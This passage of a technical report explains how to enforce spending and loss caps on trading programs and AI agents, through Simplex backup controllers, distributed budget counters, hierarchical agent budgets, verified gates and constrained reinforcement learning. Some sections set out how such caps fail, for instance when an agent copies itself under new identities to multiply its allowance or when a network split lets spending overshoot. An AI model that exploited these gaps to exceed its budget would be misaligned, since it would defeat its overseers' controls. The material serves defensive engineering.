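The milder responses can trigger more often because a mistaken warning does little harm. FIA recommends alerts before a loss limit, so that a broker and its customer can discuss what to do, and notes that some kill switches still allow orders that reduce risk. Here too, the gate must count outstanding orders. If a program holds 600 shares and already has an order to sell 400, it can sell only 200 more. If it tried to sell more than that, it could end up selling shares it doesn't own, which is a new risk.

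Stages help most with slow losses. A program losing $10 million a minute goes from the first warning to the $3 million threshold in nine seconds, which is too fast for people to discuss what to do.

### A simple controller in reserve

Unwinding positions is a task in itself, and the program that caused the loss may be the wrong one to do it. In Simplex, a general engineering design for this problem, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over when necessary.

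Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, while its backup uses the older, better understood control rules of the Boeing 747. The normal software should keep the plane in conditions that the backup can handle. Simplex rejects a command only if the backup might be unable to recover from the resulting state, so it doesn't have to decide whether each command is the best one.

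A system can therefore be in an unsafe state before it breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. The trading program is in the same situation once it has lost $4 million, because another $5 million during the delay and $2 million for closing will bring the total to $11 million. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the point of takeover, which leaves a margin based on the system's fastest rate of change and the time between checks. This margin is the r·d term from the breaker calculation.

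For the trading program, the backup could be a small program that can only cancel orders and reduce positions. Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify:

- Faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup. It might therefore need its own connection to the exchange and its own record of positions.
- The backup acts in time, which here means within the 30 seconds that the threshold assumes.
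- The backup works correctly despite the faults that the design is meant to handle.

The backup doesn't have to halt the system. An ordinary aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that fly it in a safe circle. A trading firm might likewise keep a hedged position until buyers return.

The designer must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the state is safe again, while a *latched* one waits for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. A latched design suits a loss cap better, since a brief price recovery doesn't mean anyone has fixed the fault.

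The F-16 system shows how much the takeover itself matters. Its designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order proved critical to the system's acceptance.

Simplex is harder to apply to AI agents and markets than to aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the safety layer for machines with learned controllers. But *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such designs to language-model agents an open question, because these agents fail through reasoning errors rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors.

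Proving that the backup works is difficult in a market because a program can sell its shares only if someone wants to buy them, whereas a car's brakes obey known physics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs. A trading firm could apply this idea by estimating, before each order, what it would cost to close the resulting position at buyers' current offers. The gate would refuse the order if that cost, plus the losses so far and those expected during the delay, exceeded the cap. But buyers can withdraw their offers at any moment, and are most likely to do so in a falling market, when the firm needs to sell.

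## How can many machines share one cap?

The gates described so far each kept a single running total. Suppose instead that two machines share a cap of $100 and have already spent $90. Both read the total at the same moment, and each approves a $10 payment. The total is now $110, even though each machine did its check correctly. If ten machines do this at once, the total reaches $190.

The record may not show that the cap was breached. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that the final figure can look valid if the latest write replaces earlier ones. Here each machine adds $10 to the $90 it read and writes back $100, so the record shows a total exactly at the cap.

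Machines can exceed a shared cap even when the database counts every change correctly. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, tested a database that merges simultaneous changes to a counter without losing any. Each client checked the counter before lowering it, but other clients could change it between the check and the update. The clients went past the limit, and the excess grew with the number of clients.

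### One central ledger

The simplest remedy is a single ledger that checks and updates the total in one indivisible step. The first machine's payment brings the total to $100, and the ledger rejects the second machine's payment.

This is exact, but a machine has to wait for a reply before making each payment. A round trip between Europe and the eastern United States took 96 milliseconds in the data centres that Balegas and colleagues used. A European machine that waits for each reply can therefore make only about ten payments a second.

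Heavy use can slow a ledger further. The database in the experiment rejected an update if another client had changed the counter since the last read. Half of all operations failed with 100 clients, and 90 percent failed with 200. A ledger that queues its requests avoids most of these failures. But if the ledger goes offline, no machine can spend anything.

### Splitting the cap into allowances

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes a way for slow transactions to share a database record. Databases usually locked a record until the transaction using it had finished, so a payment awaiting a person's approval could block every other transaction that needed the record. O'Neil's method instead sets aside each transaction's amount, like the reservations in the previous section, and guarantees that each transaction can later finish or cancel, in any order.

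These reservations still depend on one shared record. Each machine can approve payments without contacting that record if it holds part of the cap in advance. Suppose machines A, B, C and D each hold $25 of the cap, and A needs to pay $40. A can't approve the payment alone, even though no machine has spent anything yet, so it requests $15 of B's share.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
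| Start | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| B gives up $15 | $25 | $10 | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| A receives it | $40 | $10 | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| A pays $40 | $0 | $10 | $25 | $25 | $40 |

B must lower its allowance before A raises its own. In the second row, the allowances add up to only $85, because $15 is in transit and nobody can spend it. If A raised its allowance first, the total would briefly be $115. The demarcation protocol, a database technique from the early 1990s, is built on the same rule, which it applies to limits held at different sites.

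Balegas and colleagues' *bounded counter* does the same without a central coordinator. Each machine records how much of its allowance it has spent and how much it has given to each of the others. Only that machine changes those entries, and they only go up, so machines can merge two copies of the record by keeping the larger figure for each entry. Late or repeated messages do no harm. Machine A's copy may not yet show $15 that B has given it, but it always shows what A has spent and given away, so A's estimate of its allowance can be too low but never too high.

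The drawback is that the remaining money can end up scattered across the machines. If B, C and D have each spent $20, they hold $5 each. A's payment of $40 still fits under the cap, but it is delayed while A collects every dollar the others have left. To make such delays rarer, machines in Balegas and colleagues' system ask for more before they run out. A machine with $5 would ask one with $25 for half the difference, $10, which leaves both with $15.

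In a test that used up a counter of 6,000 units, most operations were fast. The slow ones, which had to wait for a transfer, became more frequent near the end. The system never exceeded the limit, and under light load it added about two milliseconds to each operation.

Income is easier to handle than spending. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) gives the example of a health system whose budget must stay above zero. Any site can record income immediately, but purchases draw on the site's own share. Under a cap on net loss, a trading program's profit could likewise add to its allowance. But only realised profit should count, because a price fall could wipe out an unrealised profit after the program has used the extra allowance.

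*Stingray* (2025) applies bounded counters to cryptocurrency accounts so that payments don't have to wait for the network to agree on a single order of transactions.

### When the network splits

Suppose a broken connection separates A and B from C and D while each machine still holds $25. Each pair can still spend its $50, and A can get $15 from B. But neither pair can approve a $60 payment, even though the whole $100 is unspent.

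No better protocol can avoid such refusals. Zhu and Wang prove this by considering one last unit of budget that belongs to neither side of a split. Say it is $10:

- If only the left side receives a request, a system that promises to keep serving requests must approve it.
- If only the right side receives a request, the system must approve that one for the same reason.
- If both sides receive requests, each side sees exactly what it saw before. Both approve, and the total exceeds the cap by $10.

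Random choices don't help, since both sides might still approve. Giving the $10 to one side in advance keeps the total within the cap, but then the other side has to refuse.

A firm could accept some overshoot instead. If the network splits into m parts when an amount U of the cap C is unspent, and each part keeps spending against the last total it saw, the final total can reach

C + (m − 1)·U.

With two parts and $10 left, that is $110. If the split comes before anyone has spent anything, it is $200.

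A similar problem arises when a machine stops responding and the controller gives its allowance to others after a timeout. Zhu and Wang show how this can fail. In their example, workers A and B are each allowed one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes that A has failed and returns its allowance to the pool. B uses that allowance for another payment, and then A's payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments when only two were allowed.

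However long a system waits for a reply, it can't tell whether a payment failed, because a lost request looks the same as a delayed reply. Zhu and Wang's system releases the reserved money only if the payment gateway confirms that it never accepted the request and will refuse it from now on. Otherwise the money stays reserved, or an administrator writes it off. Giving each payment a unique number stops the gateway from making the same payment twice, but it doesn't stop two different payments from using the same allowance.

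The system stayed within its budget in small-scale model checks and in a prototype whose processes the researchers deliberately crashed. Its guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that can give these confirmations, and some payment providers may not offer them.

Balegas and colleagues note that when a data centre fails permanently, other sites can recover its allowance, because the counter records what each site held. But the surviving copies of the counter may not include the failed site's latest payments. If nobody can establish what those were, the safe choice is to treat the whole allowance as spent.

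### Reporting only when a local bound is crossed

Sometimes a firm needs only a prompt warning that the total is near the cap, not approval for every payment. In *threshold monitoring*, each machine keeps its own count and reports to a coordinator when its unreported spending reaches a bound b. With k machines, less than k·b is unreported at any time, so

reported total ≤ true total < reported total + k·b.

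This assumes that reports arrive immediately. With four machines and a bound of $2.50, the error is less than $10, so the coordinator has to act when the reported total reaches $90 to be sure of acting before the true total reaches $100. The machines send at most 40 reports for $100 of spending, even if the spending is made up of thousands of tiny payments. Halving the bound halves the error but doubles the number of reports.

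The machines can send fewer reports if the bound shrinks as the total approaches the cap. With $100 left, each of the four machines can wait until it has spent $12.50 before reporting. After four reports, the machines have spent at least $50, but less than $100 if individual payments are small. The coordinator then asks every machine for its exact figure and sets new bounds for the remainder. Each round at least halves what is left, so seven rounds bring it below $1. At 16 messages a round, that takes about 112 messages, whereas a fixed bound with the same accuracy would need 400.

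Profits and losses need more room for error, since each machine's unreported amount can be positive or negative. The previous section's breaker had to trigger at a loss of $3 million. If that loss is spread over ten programs, and each reports only when its result has changed by $100,000, the reported loss could be up to $1 million too low, so the breaker must trigger at a reported loss of $2 million. If the errors mostly cancel out, a healthy strategy would trigger the breaker on about 4.6 percent of days instead of 0.27 percent.

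The coordinator also can't tell a disconnected machine from one with nothing to report. Machines therefore need to send regular signals that they are still connected, and the coordinator has to assume the worst when the signals stop. Even with these signals, a machine can keep using up the cap after it reaches its local bound, whereas an allowance would make it wait for permission.

### Budgets inside budgets

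Organisations often pass budgets down through several levels. Mohammadi's system, described in the previous section, checks every level before each action. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, mentioned in the first section, describes an alternative that checks each parent only against its own children.

With B for an agent's budget and c for its own spending, the rule is

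c + (the sum of its children's budgets) ≤ B.

The proof that an agent and everything below it then spend at most B is by induction, starting from the bottom of the tree:

1. An agent without children spends only c, which is at most B.
2. Now take an agent with children, and suppose the theorem already holds for each child. Each child's branch then spends at most that child's budget. The agent's whole branch spends at most c plus the children's budgets, which the rule keeps within B.

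Repeating the second step up to the root shows that the whole tree stays within the root's budget. Retries don't change this, because they draw on the same budgets.

A parent's own spending has to fit within its budget along with the budgets it gives its children. If only the children's budgets had to fit, a root with $100 could hand out $100 and spend another $100 itself. If every level did this, a four-level tree could spend $400. The paper's full proof closes this gap by counting the parent's spending, but a diagram in the same paper leaves it out. In the diagram's example, an orchestrator has 100 tool calls and its three sub-agents get 50, 15 and 35. Those add up to 100, so under the full rule the orchestrator couldn't make any calls itself.

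The proof assumes that every tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget, that every run ends, and that agents choose from finitely many actions. It also relies on a tracker that, as the paper describes it, lets an agent start another step whenever its recorded use is below the budget. An agent that has used 9,000 of its 10,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process) could therefore exceed its budget by starting a step that uses 6,000 more. For the theorem to hold, the tracker must count the most that the next step could use before allowing it.

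If costs are random, as they often are with language models, the theorem limits only the average total. The paper adds a formula that limits the chance of a large overshoot, but this limit is weak for small budgets. For an agent with a budget of 10,000 tokens and five steps of up to 6,000 tokens each, the formula guarantees only that the chance of using twice the budget is at most 33 percent.

This rule lets software check a plan before any agent starts, whereas Agent Contracts, a similar framework, enforces its budgets during the run. But Zhu and Wang note that this check covers the budgets at only one moment. It doesn't show whether a child can still spend money that its parent has since taken back. It also doesn't prevent double counting when branches meet. For example, if two branches each report the same remaining $20, an agent that receives both reports could count it as $40.

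### A machine-checked budget for two agents

Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, works through a shared budget in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Two agents have a budget of 10 units between them. An orchestrator commits their spending and enforces the limit of 10. A supervisor must sign any change that the team makes jointly, and signs only if the total is at most 5. The session has three steps:

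1. In a joint change, the first agent spends 2 and the second gains permission to act alone. The supervisor signs for a total of 2.
2. The second agent spends 6 by itself. The orchestrator finds that 2 + 6 is within 10 and commits the spending without asking the supervisor.
3. The supervisor withdraws the second agent's permission.

The total is now 8, but the supervisor's record still shows 2, and the supervisor would have refused to sign for 8. The limit of 5 therefore doesn't cap the total. For it to do so, the team would have to give it to the orchestrator, which would have blocked the second agent if that agent had tried to spend 9.

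The proof extends beyond this one session. The total stays within the budget whatever the agents propose and however the supervisor votes, provided that every change goes through the orchestrator and the orchestrator has the true total. The orchestrator is in effect a central ledger. Gopinath proposes spreading the checks over several machines, but that system doesn't exist yet.

The definitions also imply that the session ends in deadlock. The agents can't undo their spending, so any further joint change would require the supervisor to sign for a total of at least 8, which it will refuse to do. Neither agent may act alone, and only a joint change could restore that permission. The agents therefore can't spend the last 2 units. The proof guarantees that they won't overspend, but it doesn't guarantee that they can use the whole budget.

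### Who counts as one spender?

A cap on each spender doesn't limit total spending if a spender can copy itself. If every agent may spend $100 a day, an agent and nine copies of itself can together spend $1,000. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, but the same thing can happen by accident. Zhu and Wang note that a retry may restart a worker under a new identity. Copying a permission to a second worker is also risky because both workers could spend the same last dollar under the cap, even though the copy doesn't widen what either may do.

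Copying an agent doesn't raise the total allowance if each new identity starts with nothing and receives only what an existing holder gives up. Ten copies of an agent with a $100 allowance then have $100 between them.

The rules for creating new agents have to limit the sum of all the agents' budgets, not just the budgets of each parent and child. Gopinath proves that a system can keep adding components without breaking its rules, but only for rules about single components and parent-child pairs. One such rule is that no child's budget may exceed its parent's. A parent with $100 could have ten children with $100 each without breaking this rule, even though the children's budgets add up to $1,000.

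Someone must also decide who gets a separate top-level budget. If a company gives every new account $100 of credit, a customer who opens ten accounts gets $1,000, and correct accounting within each account won't reveal the excess. The company has to tie accounts to something hard to duplicate, such as a verified legal identity. But if too many users share one cap, one faulty program can use up everyone's allowance.

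Even verified identities don't help if nobody adds up losses across companies. A trader with a $1 million loss cap at each of five brokers can lose $5 million without exceeding any broker's cap.

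## Can a total be bounded before the software runs?

Every cap in the last section depended on a ledger or an allowance working correctly during the run. Engineers would rather prove before the market opens that a program can't exceed its cap, and whether they can depends on who controls the total. A program alone controls how many orders it sends, how many steps it computes and, if every purchase has a price limit, how much it spends. Its trading loss also depends on prices that other people set.

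### Proving that spending stays under a cap

This short program keeps its spending under a cap:

```
spent = 0
while market_is_open():
    order = next_order()
    w = most_it_can_cost(order)
    if spent + w <= cap:
        cost = send(order)      # never more than w
        spent = spent + cost
```

To prove that it works, an engineer looks for a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop begins and that every pass leaves true. Here the invariant is spent ≤ cap:

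1. At the start, spent is 0, and the cap isn't negative.
2. If a pass refuses the order, spent doesn't change.
3. If a pass sends the order, the test has already established that spent + w ≤ cap. The order costs at most w, so the new total is at most the cap.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of passes. Unlike the n·w calculation in the first section, this proof doesn't require a limit on the number of steps.

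The bound relies on the contract in the code comment, which says that no order may cost more than w. It also assumes that no other code sends orders or changes the total, and that computer arithmetic works like ordinary arithmetic. The last assumption can fail. Suppose the program counts cents in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold at most about $21.47 million. With a cap of $21.4 million and $21 million already spent, a $1 million order takes the sum past that limit. In many languages the sum then wraps round to about minus $21 million, which is under the cap, so the program sends the order. Writing the test as w <= cap - spent avoids this because, as long as costs are never negative, the invariant keeps cap - spent between zero and the cap.

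Rounding can also break a guarantee about a total. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) verifies a program that spends part of a statistical error budget on each hypothesis it tests. Because the computer rounds every result, the guarantee against overspending fails without a safety margin. With the margin, a machine-checked proof shows that no step overspends in runs of up to 10,000 steps. After T steps, the stored budget is at most T × 10,005 × 2⁻³⁸ below its exact value, or about 0.00036 after 10,000 steps.

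Khan proves the same kind of invariant for the gate on AI spending described earlier, and calls the argument "integer bookkeeping". The proof requires that only one part of the program can own the budget at a time and that the estimated price per token is never too low. Khan also checked the design with several verification tools, but whether the compiled program matches the design remains an open question.

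Working through a proof can also reveal what a cap leaves out. *Bounded Loops* (2026) limits how long an AI agent may work. Before each attempt, the controller checks the clock and gives the agent only the remaining time, so total working time never exceeds a ceiling W. The proof would fail if the controller calculated the remaining time only once, at the start. But after an attempt, the controller runs a separate check that has no time limit of its own. Only the last check can run past the ceiling, so the total time is at most W + G, where G is the longest that one check can take. With a ceiling of 60 minutes and checks of up to 5 minutes, the real limit is 65 minutes.

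### Counting steps in advance

Some programs do a varying amount of work in each call, depending on what earlier calls left behind. Suppose a program adds each incoming instruction to a waiting list and occasionally sends the whole list to the exchange. If n instructions arrive, the program needs at most 2n steps to add and send them all, because each instruction joins the list once and leaves it once. Assuming that the program could send the list n times, and that each send could take n steps, would give a limit of n² steps, which is much higher when n is large.

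*Amortised* analysis reaches this figure by giving each instruction two credits when it arrives. One covers joining the list, and the other stays with the instruction to cover leaving it. *Automatic amortised resource analysis*, which Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost introduced in 2003, lets a computer work out the credits. The tool attaches an unknown number of credits to each element of a data structure. For every operation in the code, it then writes an inequality requiring the credits available beforehand to cover those the operation uses plus those left afterwards. A standard solver looks for the smallest numbers that satisfy every inequality. In this example it finds two credits per instruction, which proves the limit of 2n for every n. If the solver finds no solution, the program may still have a limit that the method can't express.

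The same method can count orders sent or calls to a paid service, because the engineer chooses which operations to count. But the result is a formula in n, so someone still has to limit n.

Ethereum caps the fee for running a program without analyzing the program first, by charging for each step as it runs. Every instruction uses some *gas*, and the sender of a transaction sets in advance the most gas it may use and the most they will pay per unit. A limit of 200,000 units at 20 billionths of an ether each caps the fee at 0.004 ether, even if the program contains an endless loop. If the gas runs out, the network stops the program and cancels its effects, but the sender still pays the fee. The limit covers only the fee, though, and the Balancer attackers stayed within their gas limits while they drained the pools.

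### What a proof about losses has to assume

To bound a trading loss, an engineer has to assume something about prices. Suppose a program holds one position at a time and never pays more than P for it. If the price falls by at most a fraction m before the program sells, the loss on that position is at most

P·m.

If P is $1 million and m is 10 percent, P·m is $100,000. The program can keep a whole day's losses within a cap C by buying only if S + P·m ≤ C, where S is the loss it has already realised. If C is $100,000, S is $40,000 and m is still 10 percent, the program may buy at most $600,000 of shares. The proof is the same as for spending, with P·m in place of w.

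Code can enforce P but not m, and m has to cover the whole time until the program has sold. For shares bought without borrowed money, 100 percent is a safe choice for m because a share price can't fall below zero, but some other prices can. On 20 April 2020, as traders ran out of places to store oil, a US crude oil futures contract settled at minus $37.63 a barrel, down 306 percent from $18.27 at the previous close. A program holding $1 million of those contracts at the previous close would have lost about $3.06 million. A proof that assumed m was at most 100 percent would have been valid, but the loss would have exceeded its bound.

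A firm can sometimes rely on a contract instead of an assumption to limit its losses. The buyer of an option pays a fixed price for the right, but not the obligation, to make a trade later. A program that only buys options that settle in cash can't lose more than it pays for them, so proving a limit on its spending also proves a limit on its losses. However, most trading strategies need to do more than buy such options.

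### What researchers have proved about trading systems

Formal verification of trading has mostly dealt with exchanges, not with the programs that trade on them. Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore founded Aesthetic Integration, now called Imandra after its main tool. The tool takes a model of a program and either proves a statement about it or looks for a counterexample.

In 2015 the bank UBS agreed to pay about $14 million to settle SEC allegations about its US dark pool, a private venue that doesn't display orders. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, modelled the venue in about 800 lines, using its public regulatory filing. They set four goals:

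- The venue accepts no prices in finer steps than the rules allow.
- Only the disclosed restrictions can stop two matching orders from trading.
- The ranking of orders is consistent.
- No order jumps the queue.

Imandra found that the ranking could place order A above B, and B above C, without placing A above C. The filing was ambiguous, so the real software may not have had this flaw.

The goal about disclosed restrictions requires the same outcome in any two situations that differ only in other details. A monitor that watches single runs can't check this, as the section on monitors explained, but a proof can because it covers every pair of situations. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects* (Passmore, 2017) gives a similar example from the SIX Swiss Exchange, where the aim was to prove that a client's identity doesn't affect prices. Imandra found a counterexample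 to the first version of the statement, but a revised version held.

Cervesato, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Formalization of Automated Trading Systems in a Concurrent Linear Framework*, modelled a generic exchange in a logic whose rules use up facts and produce new ones, much as a trade uses up orders. They proved that the highest offer to buy always stays below the lowest offer to sell, and that trades happen only at one of these two prices. The ordering of the offers is again an invariant, because it holds when the exchange starts and every rule preserves it.

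Another group works in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) covers several properties of matching algorithms, including that nobody trades at a worse price than the limit they set. *Double Auctions* (2024) extends the work to orders for more than one unit, which took about 450 lemmas and theorems. *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (Garg and Sarswat, 2024) presents a verified program that matches ten million orders in a couple of minutes instead of a few days. Regulators could use it to check an exchange's records for trades that break the matching rules.

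None of these results bounds losses, but the property about price limits supplies the contract that the spending proof needed. If an exchange never charges a buyer more than the limit price, an order for 100 shares at a limit of $50 costs at most $5,000 plus fees. The program can use that figure as w, though it can still lose money on every trade even when prices are fair.

*Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) comes closer to addressing totals. It describes proofs about balances, rounding and other arithmetic on a trading platform at the exchange operator Bullish. The project uncovered four bugs, one of which would, under certain conditions, have overcharged traders a trillionfold on a regular payment between holders of futures. That bug was found when a check generated from the specification by the team's software failed during an ordinary test, and no proof caught it. Falda points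 out that such errors tend to be small individually but add up at high trading speeds. His proofs concern whether the platform counts money correctly, and those about balances would still hold if a trader were losing everything.

*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) contains a machine-checked theorem about coherent risk measures, the class that includes expected shortfall. The theorem doesn't show that any particular program stays within a risk limit.

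Passmore's 2017 slides suggest why losses are missing. They arrange financial software in layers, with trading venues at the bottom, then order routers, trading algorithms and, higher up, the management of a firm's holdings. A label reading "we're here" points to the venues, and another label has a question about how to reach the layers above. *Grant Olney Passmore on Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, an account of a talk he gave in 2016, reports that the company had worked mainly on venues, which are one layer below the routers, where Knight's fault occurred.

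Aesthetic Integration (2015) proposed verifying a router's "risk gate" and encoding limits for individual traders, but it reported no results. Passmore (2024), in *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, cites Knight's loss as a motivation, but the goals are still fair venues and regulatory compliance. Imandra (2026) announced the latest project in June. It is for another venue, which hasn't opened yet.

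### Proving only the gate

The spending proof does not depend on how next_order() works. That function could contain a faulty strategy or an AI model, and the total would still stay under the cap. A firm can therefore verify only the gate's few lines and leave the rest of the program unproved. This takes far less work than verifying everything, and the proof remains valid when the firm changes its strategy.

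The gate has to be the last step before the exchange. A verified gate in front of Knight's router would have received only ordinary customer orders and let them through, because the router multiplied them afterwards. The gate also needs a record that the strategy can't alter, which memory safety can help provide.

Verifying only the gate may also help firms keep their trading strategies secret. Aesthetic Integration argued that firms could prove to regulators that they follow the rules without revealing how their systems work. If the proof concerns only the gate, the regulator doesn't need to see the strategy.

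The remaining risk is that the gate enforces the wrong rule. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a gate for AI trading agents that allows a trade only if the proof assistant Lean can prove that it complies with the firm's policy. An AI model would translate the policy from English into Lean, a step Rashie identifies as the main vulnerability. If the policy limits all losses but the translation counts only realised ones, the gate can allow trades that take total losses past the limit.

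### A learned policy that complies on average

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It receives a reward after each action and gradually adjusts its *policy*, the rule that selects an action in each situation. A *constrained Markov decision process* also assigns a cost to each action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

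Here c₁ is the cost of the first step in an episode, such as a trading day, T is the number of steps, d is the budget, and E is the average over all possible episodes.

This constraint limits the average total cost across episodes, so a single episode can exceed the budget d. With d = 10, a policy complies if one episode in ten has a total cost of 100, ten times the budget, and the others have none, because the average is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

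The constraint does offer some protection. Since costs can't be negative, the probability that an episode costs x or more is at most d/x, by Markov's inequality. To guarantee that no more than one episode in 1,000 costs 100 or more, a firm would have to set d to 0.1. But this would also rule out a harmless policy that costs exactly 1 in every episode.

*Constrained Policy Optimization*, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, introduced an early method for training neural networks under such constraints. The method changes the policy in small steps. At each step, it estimates how possible changes would affect the average reward and average cost, then picks the one that raises the reward most while keeping the estimated cost within d. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far the true average cost can exceed d after a step, but the limit is loose. With a discount factor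 of 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, both common settings, it allows an excess of about 1,400 times the largest change in expected cost that the new choice of actions causes in any one situation.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

A policy can't adapt to how much of the budget is left unless it has that information. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the situation on which the policy bases each action. In the simplest version, z starts at d, and each step subtracts its cost:

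z after the step = z before the step − cost of the step.

If z falls below zero, a penalty replaces the usual reward. If the penalty is infinite, a policy that goes over budget in one episode out of ten has an infinitely bad average, so the policy from the earlier example no longer qualifies. As long as some policy can avoid the penalty, the best policy exceeds the budget with probability zero.

In practice, the penalty used in training must be finite. In one simulated task, violations became rarer as the penalty rose from 0 to 100, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large penalties disrupted the training.

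Sootla and colleagues trained each method from five random starting points and tested the resulting policies on 100 runs each. In a pendulum swing-up task, the policies that tracked the budget never exceeded it. Constrained Policy Optimization and other methods that limit average cost exceeded it in some runs. In a more complex robot navigation task, even policies that tracked the budget exceeded it in a few runs.

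A clean test record is also weaker than a proof. If 500 independent runs contain no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. For a program that trades 250 days a year, that rate would mean a violation on one or two days a year.

The program can also exceed its budget during training, a problem Sootla and colleagues leave open. If it trains by trading real money, the excess is a real financial loss. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that adjusting the budget during training can reduce these violations.

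*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes more recent work by McMahan and Zhu on a stronger guarantee, *anytime* constraints, which the running total must satisfy at every step with certainty. Their method tracks the total so far, and they show that the problem is hard to solve in general. Part of the difficulty is the number of situations to consider. With a $10,000 budget counted in cents, every market situation becomes 1,000,001 situations, one for each amount that could be left. Rounding each cost up to the next dollar reduces this to 10,001. The policy may then stop earlier than necessary, but it still won't exceed the budget.

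The same paper mentions a 2022 method that learns from samples how large a budget a task requires. Its guarantee assumes that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. Without an assumption like this, no number of samples could rule out a very rare disaster.

A firm can combine a learned policy with a gate that refuses any action whose worst case exceeds z. The gate provides the guarantee, even during training, and the policy can learn to use the budget well because it has access to z. The gate still needs a worst case for each action, which for a trading loss is P·m.

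### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a much broader use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a trading system, the specification might require the chance of losing more than $10 million in a day to stay below one in a million. The world model would have to cover how prices move and how other traders react.

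One argument for this approach is that testing has limits, since an AI system may behave differently once people rely on it. A proof covers every situation in the model, and a small program can check the proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it. AI has also made proofs much faster to produce. Falda's team had 26 unproved assumptions about the software that keeps copies of the platform's data consistent, and it estimated that one specialist would need five to seven months to prove them. With AI agents writing the proofs and conventional software checking them, the team finished in 17 hours.

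Critics consider the world model the weakest part of this approach. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to a model, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough for strong guarantees. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem. A verifier whose model ruled out oil prices below zero would still have approved the program that lost $3.06 million.

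Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as the range of events it allows includes what does happen. The P·m calculation already works this way, since it limits how far the price can fall without predicting the price. A wider range makes the assumption safer but the program less useful. With a loss cap of $100,000, the largest permitted position shrinks quickly:

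| Largest assumed price fall | Largest position |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 |
| 100% | $100,000 |
| 306% | about $32,700 |

A firm can also monitor whether prices stay within the range and switch to a simple backup when they don't, but by then the price move has already caused a loss.

The objection is weak for a spending cap, because the world model need only state that no order costs more than w, and the exchange's own rules can guarantee that. The objection is much stronger for trading losses, partly because a program's own orders can move the price. Knight's orders probably moved prices in 2012. A value of m based on ordinary days would have been too low for some of the shares Knight traded, unless a gate had also kept its positions small.

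## How well do loss and exposure limits work inside trading firms?

Trading firms can prove little about their losses in advance, so they depend on limits that operate while they trade. US and European rules require many such limits, nearly all on orders or exposure, but neither set of rules requires a cap on losses.

### What the rules require

Rule 15c3-5, the US market access rule, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule covers securities but not futures, so it would not apply to a sale like the one in May 2010.

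The rule sets no dollar thresholds and doesn't define how to measure exposure. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leave the thresholds to the broker's business judgment, but the broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold "meaningfully limits" its exposure. A broker that uses separate control systems for different exchanges must also coordinate them.

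Whether an exposure limit works can depend on how the broker measures exposure. A $1 million limit on holdings would never have stopped the faulty strategy in the first section, but the same limit on the day's total purchases would have stopped it after 198 purchases and a loss of about $20,000.

The EU's requirements are in a regulation known as RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. It is more specific than the US rule about which controls a firm must have:

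| Control | Required in | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or capital threshold | US | Total exposure |
| Market and credit risk limits | EU | Total exposure, or another total the firm chooses |
| Maximum order size | US, EU | A single order |
| Price check | US, EU | The prices at which orders may go out |
| Message limit | EU | The number of messages sent to an exchange |
| Repeated execution limit | EU | How often a strategy trades before a person re-enables it |
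| Daily loss limit | Neither | The day's loss |

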